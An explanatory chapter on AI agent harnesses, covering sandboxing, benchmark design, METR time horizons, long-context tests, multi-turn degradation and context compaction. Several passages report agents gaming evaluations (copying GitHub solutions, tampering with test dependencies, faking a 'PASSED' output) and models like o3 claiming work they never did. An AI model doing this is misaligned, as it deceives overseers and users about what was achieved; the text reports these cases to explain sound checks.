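### What the harness decides

The pseudocode leaves several decisions to the builder:

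| Decision | Options, from loosest to strictest |
|---|---|
| Which actions need approval | None; those that leave the sandbox or are hard to undo; all of them |
| What runs in a sandbox | Nothing; the harness's own shell, as in Codex; every tool |
| When to cut a run short | Never; after a set number of calls or tokens, or a set time or cost |
| What counts as finished | Any message without a tool call; a special "finished" call; a result that passes a check |
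| Who checks the result | Nobody; the same model; another model or a test program; a person |

These choices affect one another. An agent that needs approval at its third step may wait all night for an answer, so a builder who wants long unattended runs has to rely more on the sandbox. A low spending limit protects against an agent that keeps repeating the same steps, but it also cuts off runs that would have succeeded. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR gives each evaluation run a token limit and a time limit, and afterwards checks whether the model had enough tokens. Software and reviewers also flag runs that may have cheated, and several people then examine them.

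### Rules in the prompt and rules in the harness

A builder can write "do not change files outside this folder" in the instructions, or run the shell in a sandbox that can't write anywhere else. The written rule is part of the model's input and makes forbidden calls less likely. The sandbox takes effect after the model has written a call, so it works the same way regardless of why the model wrote it. Codex does both. Its permissions message describes the sandbox, which helps the model avoid commands that will fail, but the sandbox would still block the same writes if the message were deleted.

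*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) repairs a benchmark in which agents change real software projects and hidden tests grade the result. The old instructions told agents not to edit tests. The new version replaces that instruction with code in the grading program that undoes any such edits before the hidden tests run, so they can't raise the score.

The researchers also blocked network access. One leading model had copied published solutions word for word from GitHub, a site that hosts software projects, on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks.

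But an enforced rule covers only what the builder thought of. When the network was blocked, some agents that couldn't download a fix altered the stored copies of software packages the tests relied on, or supplied a fake version of a package. Dan and colleagues therefore copy the agent's changes to the project into a clean environment and run the tests there.

Some rules, such as "keep the change small" and "follow the style of the existing code", have to stay in the prompt because no program can check them reliably.

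### Where the goal and the plan are

An agent can work on one task for hours, so it is natural to think of it as holding a goal in mind throughout. The model does not carry one from call to call. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, write each step as:

aₜ ~ π(· | c(sₜ))

Here sₜ is everything the agent has accumulated by step t, including any stored memory. The harness uses the rule c to build the context from sₜ, and aₜ is the output the model π samples given that context. The model receives only c(sₜ).

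In the Codex example, the goal is the user's sentence about the diagram, and that sentence is in the input of every call. The weights contain a general tendency, learned in training, to carry tasks through, but nothing about this README.

An agent can keep a plan in several places. The model may write one in its reasoning, which later calls can use if the harness keeps it. Codex also offers a tool called update_plan, which requires only the plan as an argument. Such a tool doesn't need to change the project, because the call itself puts the plan in the history. A plan saved in a file can outlast the conversation. The model may also prepare for later steps without writing anything down, as in the rhyming experiments.

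An agent's goal and any written plan are text, so the agent is easy to redirect. A person can edit the plan file between two calls, and the model will normally follow the new version once it has read the file again. If the harness dropped both the user's request and the plan, the model would have to guess the task from whatever remained, such as a half-edited file.

### How the loop goes wrong

Suppose the model writes, "I've found the right part of the README and will add the diagram next." The message contains no tool call, so the harness treats it as the final answer and ends the turn before the diagram is added. The model might have added it if the harness had called the model again.

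The Harmony format reduces this risk by putting progress notes and final answers in separate channels. A harness can also require a special "finished" call, or call the model again if the plan has unfinished items. These checks can cause the opposite problem, where the model stops to ask a sensible question and the harness makes it carry on without an answer.

An agent may repeat a step that has already failed. If a command fails because a package is missing and the harness returns only "failed", the model's next input is nearly the same as its last, so the same command may still be the most likely output. Returning the full error message makes a different command more likely. The agent may also repeat a failed step if the harness removes the record of the failure when it shortens a long history. As a simple guard, the harness can count identical calls and stop the loop after a few.

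Reporting errors late also causes trouble. Zhang and colleagues propose measuring "control lag", the number of steps between the harness detecting a problem and the model receiving the correction. If a test fails at step 10 and the model doesn't receive the result until step 14, it has taken four steps as if its code worked.

Agents also sometimes announce success without testing their work. "All tests pass" is a likely ending for a programming task, so a model can write it even when the history contains no test run, much as o3 claimed to have run code that it hadn't run. To catch this, the harness can run the tests itself and return any failures to the model.

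The agent must not be able to interfere with the check, though. The benchmark that Dan and colleagues repaired originally ran its tests in the sandbox the agent had just used. They showed that a script could get full marks without changing the project's code, by replacing the Python program with one that printed "PASSED". Tests can also miss errors when nothing has tampered with them. In one task they discarded, the tests covered only the error cases of a new storage feature, so a version that never stored anything would have passed.

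### Do small errors add up?

A common argument holds that agents can't be reliable on long tasks because small errors multiply. If each of n steps succeeds with probability p, and one failure ruins the task, then:

P(success) = pⁿ

At 99% per step, 100 steps all succeed only 37% of the time. Half of all tasks fail by about step 69.

The result changes a lot if the agent can notice and repair its mistakes. Let r be the share of errors that it catches and fixes:

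P(success) = (1 − (1 − p)(1 − r))ⁿ

If r is 0.9, the chance of a lasting error falls from 1% to 0.1% per step, and the agent completes 100 steps without one about 90% of the time. This tenfold reduction lets the agent complete tasks about ten times as long at the same success rate. The loop makes the reduction possible because each result gives the agent a chance to discover an error.

The formula still leaves out several things. Some errors are easier to catch than others. A mistyped command produces an error message immediately, while a misunderstood request may produce none and go unnoticed until the user reads the result. Repairs also take extra steps, each of which can go wrong. And errors are not independent, because a mistake stays in the history and can mislead later calls.

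Tasks differ in difficulty as well. Suppose an agent's chance of success per step is 99.9% on half of its tasks and 98% on the other half. Over 100 steps, it completes 90% of the first group and 13% of the second, or 52% overall. Applying the formula to the average chance per step, 98.95%, would predict 35%.

METR's results for GPT-5, released in August 2025, show how large these differences are. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had been an independent coin toss, six attempts at a task would all succeed less than 2% of the time. Most failures on these tasks therefore happened because something about particular tasks was beyond that model in that harness, not because of random slips that another attempt would avoid.

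### How long a task agents can complete

METR measures a task by how long it takes a skilled person. For each model, it fits a curve of roughly this form to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a task takes a human, b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. If h were 4 hours and b were 1, the model would complete 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks.

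*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on METR's new, harder tasks. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and the current doubling time is about 3.6 months. If each minute of human work counts as a step in the compounding formula, a one-hour horizon at 50% success implies a lasting error in about 1.2% of steps, and a 27-hour horizon implies a lasting error in about 0.04%. The comparison is rough because the tasks changed in between. But anyone who used the compounding argument in early 2025 to rule out day-long tasks was assuming an error rate that has since fallen substantially.

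A time horizon measures the length of tasks by how long they take people, not how long an agent can run. METR says agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A 27-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a model can be trusted with a day's work, since by definition it fails half of the tasks that take people that long.

The figures are also imprecise. In January 2026, METR (2026) noted that its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, 4 hours 49 minutes, had a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were systematically wrong by as much as people's times differ from one another. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

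Doublings of the time horizon may also differ in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) compared how long 228 tasks take humans with how difficult they are for 26 models. Among tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for the models. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

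The larger doubt is whether results on these tasks carry over to ordinary work. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, and its researchers have found that agents do worse on messier tasks and when graders judge the work as a whole. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates of METR's 80% horizon with data from inside two AI companies. The estimates are 33 times as long as the horizon on OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as on Google's. Naam extrapolated the estimates from general benchmark scores, which may explain part of the gap, but a gap that large is hard to explain by extrapolation alone. A builder shouldn't expect an agent to reach the benchmark horizon on a typical office task.

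### How much depends on the harness

All these scores measure a model and its harness together. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, held the model fixed and changed the harness, which researchers also call a scaffold. GAIA is a set of questions that require several steps, such as searching the web and reading files. Changing the harness moved one Claude Opus model's accuracy by as much as 28 percentage points. Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on the harness, but on the harder questions, the most capable Anthropic model gained the most from a more structured harness.

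Zhang and colleagues collected similar cases from coding benchmarks:

| Model | Benchmark | Lower score | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | SWE-bench Pro | 45.9% with a standard harness | 55.4% with Claude Code |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | SWE-bench Verified Mini | 34% with a general-purpose harness | 68% with SWE-Agent |
| GPT-5 (medium effort) | SWE-bench Verified Mini | 12% with a general-purpose harness | 46% with SWE-Agent |

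They argue that on long tasks, differences between harnesses often matter at least as much as differences between leading models. On SWE-bench Pro, six leading models scored within 4.9 points of each other in the standard harness, while changing the harness changed Opus 4.5's score by 9.5 points. This is a good reason to be cautious about leaderboards, but the comparison favours their thesis because it uses models with similar scores and two harnesses with very different ones.

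Other tests have found little difference between harnesses. METR found that the specialised products Claude Code and Codex raised the time horizons of Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 no more than its own simple harnesses did. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% on a software benchmark with a harness of about 100 lines of Python, against 77.6% with a much larger one. Reported scores for the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet had ranged from 33.6% to 53.6%. In the tests by Dan and colleagues, the choice of harness changed the cost of open-weight models more than their accuracy.

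These results are compatible if a poorly suited harness greatly reduces performance while competent ones perform about equally well. SWE-Agent was designed for repairing software, unlike the general-purpose harness in the table. A builder probably gains more from giving the model a few well-chosen tools and clear results than from adding features. In one case that Zhang and colleagues cite, the software company Vercel cut an agent's tools from 15 to 2, and the agent's success rate rose from 80% to 100%.

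The best harness may also depend on the model. *SciWorkBench* (2026) ran four models on scientific tasks in both Claude Code and Codex. GLM-5.3-Flash and Kimi K3 consistently did better in Claude Code, while Gemini 3.5 Flash consistently did better in Codex. How much the choice of harness changes the ranking of models depends on the benchmark. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how closely rankings of the same models matched across harnesses, with 1 meaning full agreement. Agreement was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard but only 0.15 on OnlineMind2Web, where the uncertainty range was very wide (0.004 to 0.58).

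In a small test, chance can account for part of the difference between harnesses. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that changing the harness moved GPT-4o's score on 15 customer-service tasks by up to four tasks, but single runs varied by about two tasks by chance. A builder choosing between harnesses should run each task several times with the model they plan to use.

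## Judging how well a model uses a long context

Every tool result makes an agent's history longer, so anyone building an agent for long tasks needs to know how much text the model can use effectively. The context window size that companies advertise is only a limit on how much text fits. A model may accept a long document and still miss a sentence in it, or find every relevant sentence and fail to combine them.

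A model's success at finding one fact in a long context is weak evidence that it can combine many facts from that context. Suppose a lawyer gives a model 300 contracts. The model can say when the Leeds lease ends by finding one date. To say which supplier the client would owe most if it cancelled every contract today, the model has to take several terms from each contract and compare the results.

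### Does the text fit?

Anthropic's *Models overview* gives a window of one million tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, with replies of up to 128,000 tokens. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which the input can use at most 922,000, leaving 128,000 for the reply. According to CodingFleet, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro also came with one-million-token windows, so window size no longer distinguishes most leading models.

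Anthropic equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages, so a million is about 2,500 pages, though this depends on the tokenizer.

A chat app may give a model a smaller context window than developers get. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists 500,000 tokens for Claude Fable 5 in chat, half of what the model supports. Models not on that list get 200,000 tokens.

Three things can happen when a conversation reaches the limit:

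- **The service returns an error.** This is the usual result when the input alone is too long, and the model never runs.
- **The reply stops early.** OpenAI counts input, reasoning and visible output towards the same limit, and warns that it may cut off anything beyond it. If the input to GPT-6 Astra takes 922,000 tokens and the model reasons for 125,000, only 3,000 remain for the answer.
- **Software removes the oldest items.** Some chat programs do this automatically. OpenAI's interface has also offered a setting that drops items from the start of the conversation instead of returning an error.

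When a conversation is too long for the model's context, an error is the easiest outcome to deal with, because the builder notices it. If software removes old messages instead, the user may still see the whole conversation on the screen. If the first message said never to email customers, the model no longer has that rule, and the user can't tell from its reply. A builder can catch this by comparing the number of input tokens the provider reports with the length of the stored history.

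### Can the model find a fact?

In November 2023, the developer Greg Kamradt hid a sentence about San Francisco in a collection of essays and asked GPT-4 Turbo about it, varying the length of the text and the position of the sentence. This became known as the needle-in-a-haystack test. The model began to miss the sentence when the text was longer than about 73,000 tokens, mostly when the sentence was in the first half but not right at the start.

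*Lost in the Middle*, a 2023 paper by Nelson Liu and others, gave models a question and a set of passages, only one of which contained the answer. With 20 passages, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered about 76% of questions correctly when the right passage came first, 63% when it came last and 54% when it was in the middle. With no passages, it answered 56% correctly, slightly more than when the right passage was in the middle.

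Later models found such needles easily, partly because the question usually shared words with the hidden sentence. NoLiMa, a 2025 test, removes most of this overlap. For example, the text mentions that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question asks which character has been to Dresden. The model has to recognize that the opera house is in Dresden. Of 13 models with windows of at least 128,000 tokens, 11 scored less than half as well at 32,000 tokens as they did on short texts. GPT-4o, one of the other two, fell from 99.3% to 69.7%.

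*Context Rot*, published the same year by the database company Chroma, tested 18 models on simple tasks and changed only the length or content of the surrounding text. Scores fell as the input grew, and fell faster when the question was less similar to the answer. Adding sentences that looked like the answer but were wrong also lowered scores. Models did better when the researchers shuffled the sentences of the surrounding essays, which nobody has convincingly explained.

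OpenAI's MRCR test uses such near-copies deliberately. The model receives a long conversation in which the user has made the same request several times, such as for a poem about a particular animal. It then has to reproduce one of the replies, say the third. In the version below there are eight matching requests, and the score measures how closely the output matches the right reply:

| Model | 256,000–512,000 tokens | 512,000–1 million tokens |
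|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Not given | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | Not given | 36.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | Not given | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5% | 73.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100.0% | 96.3% |

The last two rows come from OpenAI and the others from CodingFleet. OpenAI reports each model's best score at any level of reasoning effort. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 17.7 points lower on the longer texts than on the shorter ones, and GPT-6 Astra scored 3.7 points lower. The programmer Simon Willison commented that OpenAI may have "vanquished" a long-standing problem. That seems fair for finding and copying text, at least in GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI left the Claude and Gemini columns of its comparison empty, so we can't tell from these figures how far other companies have caught up.

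### Can the model reason over all of it?

GraphWalks, another OpenAI test, fills the context with a list of links between nodes, such as "A → B". In the "parents" task, the model has to list every node that links to a given one. In the "BFS" (breadth-first search) task, it has to list the nodes a certain number of steps from a starting node. The second task is harder because the nodes the model finds at each step determine what it has to look for next.

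The score, F1, combines precision P, the share of listed nodes that are correct, with recall R, the share of correct nodes that the model lists:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If the right answer has ten nodes and the model lists eight, six of them correct, then precision is 0.75, recall is 0.6 and F1 is about 0.67.

Agentpedia summarises the results in Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mythos 5 is the same model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards. On BFS, its score fell from 91.1 with 256,000 tokens to 79.4 with a million, while the older Opus 4.8 fell from 85.9 to 68.1. On the parents task, Mythos 5 still scored 97.5 with a million tokens.

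Mythos 5 can therefore find links in a very long text almost perfectly and still do noticeably worse when it has to follow them. Part of this gap may come from small search errors that build up along the path, because missing one link can hide all the nodes beyond it. Whatever its cause, the gap affects a user who needs the final answer.

Newer models have reduced the loss from long contexts much more for finding text than for reasoning over it. On MRCR, which tests finding text, GPT-6 Astra loses about 4% of its score between the two length ranges. On BFS, which tests reasoning over the text, Mythos 5 loses 13% of its score between 256,000 and a million tokens, and Opus 4.8 loses 21%. The NoLiMa and Chroma figures describe models several generations old and shouldn't be quoted as current.

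The newer tests also use tidier text than most real documents. A list of links, for example, contains no ambiguous clauses or outdated drafts. The lawyer can get better evidence by choosing some questions with known answers and asking each one twice, once with only the relevant contracts and once with all 300. The difference between the scores shows how much the extra text hurts that model's performance on that work.

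### Why performance falls before the limit

One explanation is that attention becomes spread over too many tokens. The attention weights described earlier have to add up to 1. Suppose one token is relevant and its score is higher by g than those of N other tokens, which all score the same. Its weight is:

weight = eᵍ / (eᵍ + N)

With a gap of g = 10, the relevant token gets a weight of 0.69 among 10,000 others but only 0.02 among a million. Keeping the same weight would require g to rise by about 4.6. The arithmetic is certain, but it describes only one comparison in one layer. A trained network makes many such comparisons and can learn to produce larger gaps, so it is only conjecture that this loss of weight causes the failures in the tests.

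Position is another possible cause. Most current models mark a token's position by rotating its query and key, two numbers at a time. When the network compares tokens at positions t and s, each pair of numbers contributes an amount proportional to:

cos((t − s)θ + φ)

Here θ is the speed of rotation for that pair, and φ depends on the content of the tokens. In Meta's Llama 2, the slowest pair needs about 54,000 tokens to complete a full turn, but the model was trained on texts of 4,096 tokens, which cover only about 8% of a turn. Longer texts produce angles that did not occur in training, and open models break down on texts much longer than those they were trained on unless developers adjust the rotation.

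One adjustment divides every position by a constant. Dividing by 8 fits 32,768 positions into the original range, but neighbouring tokens are only an eighth of a step apart, and the model needs more training to handle them well. The makers of the leading commercial models publish little about their designs, so it is unknown whether such adjustments still make those models perform worse.

Training data probably matters too. Few texts run to several hundred thousand tokens, and fewer still have endings that depend on details near the beginning. A model therefore gets little practice at using such details unless its developer creates long tasks that require it. The recent jump in MRCR scores is consistent with developers adding such tasks, but it could have other causes.

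The evidence is best for distracting and contradictory text, because researchers can add it while keeping the question the same.

| Explanation | Established | Conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Attention spread over many tokens | A token's weight falls as others are added, if the gaps between scores stay the same | This causes the failures in long-context tests |
| Positions beyond those in training | Open models break down far past their training length without an adjustment | Adjusted positions still harm leading models |
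| Few long examples in training | Long texts with distant connections are rare | Their rarity explains much of the loss |
| Distracting or contradictory text | Adding it lowers scores on the same question | Any particular account of what goes wrong inside the network |

### Instructions that arrive over several turns

Contradictory text can cause trouble even when the context is nowhere near full. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split each of 600 complete instructions into small pieces called shards. A second model played the user and revealed at most one shard per turn.

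In one of their maths problems, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long it will take him to have 60. In the divided version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready, and gives the rate, the target and the melting later. A model that answers as soon as it has the rate and the target will answer three hours. Once the user mentions the melting, the model should change its answer to five, but its context now contains its own confident answer of three.

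The researchers ran 15 models on six kinds of task, with ten runs for each instruction and format, for a total of more than 200,000 conversations. They also tried giving the model all the shards at once, as a list in a single message. GPT-4.1's scores were typical of the larger models:

| Task | Original instruction | Shards in one message | Shards over several turns | Share of original score kept |
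|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing Python code | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 | 75% |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 | 49% |
| Calls to software tools | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 | 66% |
| Describing a table in words | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 | 52% |
| Maths problems | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 | 77% |
| Summarising documents | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 | 50% |

The last column averages 62%, so GPT-4.1 lost an average of 38% of its score. The same calculation for all 15 models gives an average loss of 39%, the figure in the paper's abstract. These losses are relative, so a fall from 50 to 25 counts as much as a fall from 100 to 50.

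A figure caption in the same paper gives the loss as 35%, which the main text doesn't explain. The caption may refer to the 35-point fall in the average score, from about 84 to 49, on the four tasks that models either pass or fail. The introduction reports a drop of 25 points, from 90% to 65%. The 39% is the best number to quote because anyone can recalculate it from the published scores.

The new wording of the instructions explains little of the loss, because the models kept 95% of their original scores on average when they received all the shards in one message. The models also did not have fewer chances to succeed in conversation. On the pass-or-fail tasks, a conversation ended in success as soon as any answer was right, so a model that answered early could make several attempts.

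### Lost aptitude and lost reliability

Laban and colleagues divided the loss into two parts by comparing the ten runs of each instruction. Aptitude is the 90th percentile of the scores, which represents a good run. Unreliability is the gap between good and bad runs:

unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

When models received instructions over several turns instead of in one complete message, their aptitude fell by 16% on average and their unreliability rose by 112%. The best and worst multi-turn runs of the same instruction differed by about 50 points. The researchers conclude that models mostly become less reliable and lose only a little ability.

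The division between aptitude and unreliability is less clear for tasks that a model either passes or fails. With the usual way of calculating percentiles, a model that passes anywhere from two to eight of ten runs gets an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 100, so a fall from eight passes to two would change neither number. The result does show that models could still solve many of the divided tasks some of the time, which makes starting again a sensible thing to try.

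Lowering the temperature didn't solve the problem. With complete instructions, setting it to zero reduced GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8. Over several turns, unreliability stayed at about 30, even when the simulated user's temperature was also zero. A difference of one token in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation. The two reasoning models in the study, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others. Their replies were 33% longer on average, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions.

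### Relying on premature answers

Laban and colleagues found that models often proposed full solutions before they had the information they needed, and then relied too heavily on those solutions. Later answers grew longer as the models revised earlier ones instead of starting again. Models also gave too much weight to the first and last turns and too little to those in between, a conversational version of the "lost in the middle" effect.

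Their most informative test added one more user message at the end, which repeated all the shards. The averages below cover the four pass-or-fail tasks:

| What the model received | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Shards over several turns | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| The same, then a message repeating them all | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| All shards in one message, with no earlier conversation | 84.4 | 90.9 |

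In the last two rows, the final message contains everything the model needs. The main difference is whether the context also includes the earlier conversation, and the models scored 18 and 14 points lower when it did. This is good evidence that a model's own earlier replies can harm its later ones. It agrees with the maths results described earlier, where removing those replies partly restored performance.

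The problem doesn't affect every long exchange. When a document to be translated arrived two sentences at a time, neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4o mini did clearly worse than with the whole document, because the earlier translations stayed correct as new sentences were added. But splitting an instruction into just two parts made both models less reliable.

All the users were simulated. Laban and colleagues think their figures are probably underestimates because real conversations are harder. This isn't obvious, because a real person who knew about the melting snow would probably object to an answer of three hours, while the simulated user moved on to the next fact.

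### Is the model unreliable, or has it misunderstood?

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, build their reply on this point. They argue that guessing early is reasonable for a model trained to be helpful, and that the failure lies in how it interprets the user. For instance, a model may take the next fact as approval of its last answer when the user meant it as a correction. They write the chance of a response R, given the conversation C, as a sum over the possible intentions I:

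P(R | C) = Σ P(R | I) · P(I | C)

A model's success rate depends on how often it correctly identifies the task it has been given and how often it can then carry that task out. If a model identifies the right task only half the time and solves 95% of the tasks it identifies correctly, it will succeed about 48% of the time.

A mediator is meant to improve the second factor. This model reads the conversation and writes one complete request in the user's voice, and a separate assistant receives only that request. The mediator follows general rules that another model wrote after comparing failed conversations with successful single messages, using five examples from each task. One rule is to collect facts only from the user and ignore the assistant's replies.

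Liu and colleagues tested this on the four pass-or-fail tasks, with newer models as well as GPT-4o mini:

| Model | Complete instruction | Several turns | Several turns with mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.1 | 48.5 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 |

(The paper lists GPT-5.2's first score as 92.7, but the four task results average 91.1.) The mediator recovered about three fifths of the loss in each model. Giving GPT-4o mini a summary of the conversation, or facts retrieved by a memory system, raised its score by only one to three points.

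The mediator clearly helps, but Liu and colleagues overstate the theory behind it. They argue that larger models cannot solve the problem because the user has left out necessary information. Information is missing in the early turns, but by the last turn the user has supplied every shard, and models do well when they receive the same shards in one message. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the model usually has the facts. They also say that performance drops by a constant 60% or so across models, but they appear to have confused the share of the score that Laban's models kept with the share they lost.

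The mediator's success doesn't show which of the two explanations is right either, because the mediator both states the request clearly and removes the assistant's earlier mistakes from the context. The results with the repeated shards suggest that both changes matter. For GPT-4o mini, repeating the shards added 16 points, and removing the old conversation added another 18. Some of the 16-point gain may come from having one more attempt.

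Liu and colleagues' results are also a partial replication. The team put the shards in a more natural order, which should have made the conversations easier to follow, but GPT-5.2 still lost 47% of its score. Better models still had the problem at that point. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 now have several successors, so it is uncertain how much the leading models of late 2026 lose.

Users can get much of the mediator's benefit themselves. Laban and colleagues suggest asking the chatbot to consolidate everything the user has said so far, then pasting the result into a new conversation. In the snowball example, the new conversation would contain the rate, the target and the melting, but not the earlier answer of three hours.

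## Keeping a long task within the context window

Suppose an agent starts with 15,000 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions, and each step adds 3,000 tokens of reasoning, tool calls and results. After n steps, the context contains 15,000 + 3,000n tokens. If the harness makes room once the total exceeds 200,000, it first does so after step 62. A window of one million tokens would postpone this to step 329, but the model would usually be less accurate with the much longer context.

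The table lists six ways to free up space in the context window, roughly in order of how much they change the way the agent works. Builders often combine them.

| Method | What the model still has | What it loses | Extra cost | Tasks it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the oldest messages | Recent steps, word for word | Everything older, often including the request | Processing the remaining text again | Casual chat, where early messages stop mattering |
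| Clear old tool results | All messages and calls, and recent results | Old file contents and search results | Processing text again; repeated tool calls | Reading a lot of material that the agent can fetch again |
| Summarise the history | A summary, sometimes with recent steps | Exact wording, small details and some rules | A model call that reads the whole history | Long conversations; tasks with clear progress |
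| Write notes to a file | Whatever the agent wrote down, once it reads the file | Whatever it didn't write down | Tool calls to write and read | Work with milestones, such as software projects |
| Fetch material when needed | References, and the pieces it has fetched | Anything it doesn't think to look for | A step for each fetch | Large collections of which each step needs little |
| Use a sub-agent | A short report | The sub-agent's steps and most of its evidence | A second context with its own instructions | Self-contained research questions |

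### Cutting messages and clearing tool results

The simplest program deletes the oldest steps of the conversation until the rest fits. It should delete each tool call together with its result, because the model can't make sense of one without the other. The user's request is usually among the oldest messages, so a program that deletes only by age removes the goal first. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, put standing instructions, such as a request for metric units, in the first message of long conversations. A program that kept only the last five turns lost the instruction almost every time.

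Cutting steps also keeps the server from reusing much of the cache. If the harness drops one step before every call, the server must reprocess about 185,000 tokens each time. At the Claude Fable 5.2 prices given earlier, that costs $1.85 per call, compared with $0.04 to read the same tokens from the cache. The harness can avoid most of this expense by dropping 30 steps at once and then none for a while.

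Clearing old tool results removes less and often frees nearly as much space. *The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues, 2025), a study from the software company JetBrains, found that tool output made up about 84% of the tokens in a coding agent's average turn. According to Anthropic's *Context editing*, once the input exceeds a threshold, 100,000 tokens by default, Anthropic's server replaces the oldest results with a short placeholder and keeps the three most recent. The tool calls stay, so the model can still tell that it opened a file and can open it again. The builder's own copy of the history stays complete.

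If tool results take up 2,500 of the 3,000 tokens in each step, clearing all but the last three results at step 62 frees 147,500 tokens and leaves 53,500 in the context. But the other 500 tokens from each step remain. By step 356, the context exceeds 200,000 tokens even if the harness keeps clearing old results, so a very long task also needs another method.

Fetching a result again works well for a file that hasn't changed, but it can't recover a test result from before the agent edited the code, or the earlier version of a web page that has since changed. Each clearing also breaks the cache match, so Anthropic lets builders set a minimum number of tokens to clear at a time.

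### Summarising the history

In compaction by summary, the harness has a model summarise the conversation, replaces the history with the summary, and continues. Anthropic's *Compaction* describes a version that runs on the company's server. When the input passes a threshold, Claude writes a summary, the server stores it in a special block, and on later requests the server ignores everything before that block. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* recommends a newer option in which the builder requests the summary, so the harness can wait until the agent has finished a piece of work.

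A summary is cheap if it is requested at the end of the existing history, because the server can read that history from the cache. At Fable 5.2 prices, reading 201,000 cached tokens costs $0.04 and writing a 3,000-token summary costs $0.12. The next call starts from 18,000 tokens, and the context fills up again 61 steps later. A 300-step task goes through four compactions, and each summary after the first is based partly on the previous summary.

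In the Anthropic guide *Context engineering*, He (2026) ran a research agent that read eight documents of about 41,000 tokens each. Without management, the context grew to 335,279 tokens, 96% of which were file contents. Clearing kept it to 173,137 tokens. With compaction, a 2,783-token summary replaced the history, and the agent finished with a context of 5,829 tokens.

He then searched the summary for six details. It contained the three facts central to the task but none of the three figures from the documents' appendix tables. The test was crude, since strings such as "18" could appear for other reasons, but the pattern is unsurprising. Anthropic advises against compaction for tasks that depend on precise recall of early details or the exact state of many variables.

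The same run shows why the threshold has to be well below the context window. He set it at 180,000 tokens, but four documents arrived in one step and took the context from about 169,000 tokens to 333,000. The summariser must have read all of that, which a model with a 200,000-token window could not have done. A builder should leave enough space for the largest step the agent might take and for the summary.

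### Notes, fetching on demand and sub-agents

An agent can also keep its own notes in a file and read them back after a compaction. Unlike a summary, the notes stay the same when the harness compacts the history. *Anthropic Context Engineering* describes an agent playing Pokémon that used notes to keep exact tallies over thousands of steps. The next section covers memory that outlasts the current task.

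Notes help only if the agent writes them before the material it needs is removed from the context. In another of He's runs, with clearing, compaction and notes all switched on, the agent wrote notes on the first four documents before compaction and read those notes back afterwards. It wrote notes on the other four after the summary had replaced them, so those notes could draw only on the summary and on what the model had learned in training. To reduce this risk, Anthropic warns Claude when clearing is about to happen, so that it can save what it needs.

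Fetching on demand keeps most of the material out of the context from the start. For example, the lawyer with 300 contracts could give the model a list of file names and a tool to open them. At 20 tokens per name, the list takes only 6,000 tokens. This works well for finding when one lease ends. To compare all 300 contracts, the agent would have to open each one, write the relevant terms in its notes, and clear the contract from the context before opening the next.

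A sub-agent is a second agent loop with a separate context. The main agent writes a brief, the harness starts the sub-agent with it, and the main agent receives only the final report, as a tool result. According to The Daily Compress' *Effective Context Engineering for AI Agents* (2026), which summarises Anthropic's advice, a sub-agent may use tens of thousands of tokens and return 1,000 to 2,000. Giving the 20-step search in the example above to a sub-agent would add about 2,000 tokens to the main context instead of 60,000, although the search itself would use at least as many tokens as before.

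The sub-agent receives only the parts of the earlier conversation that the harness gives it. If the user said not to contact suppliers and the brief omits this, the sub-agent won't have that instruction. The main agent also can't check the sub-agent's report against evidence it never received.

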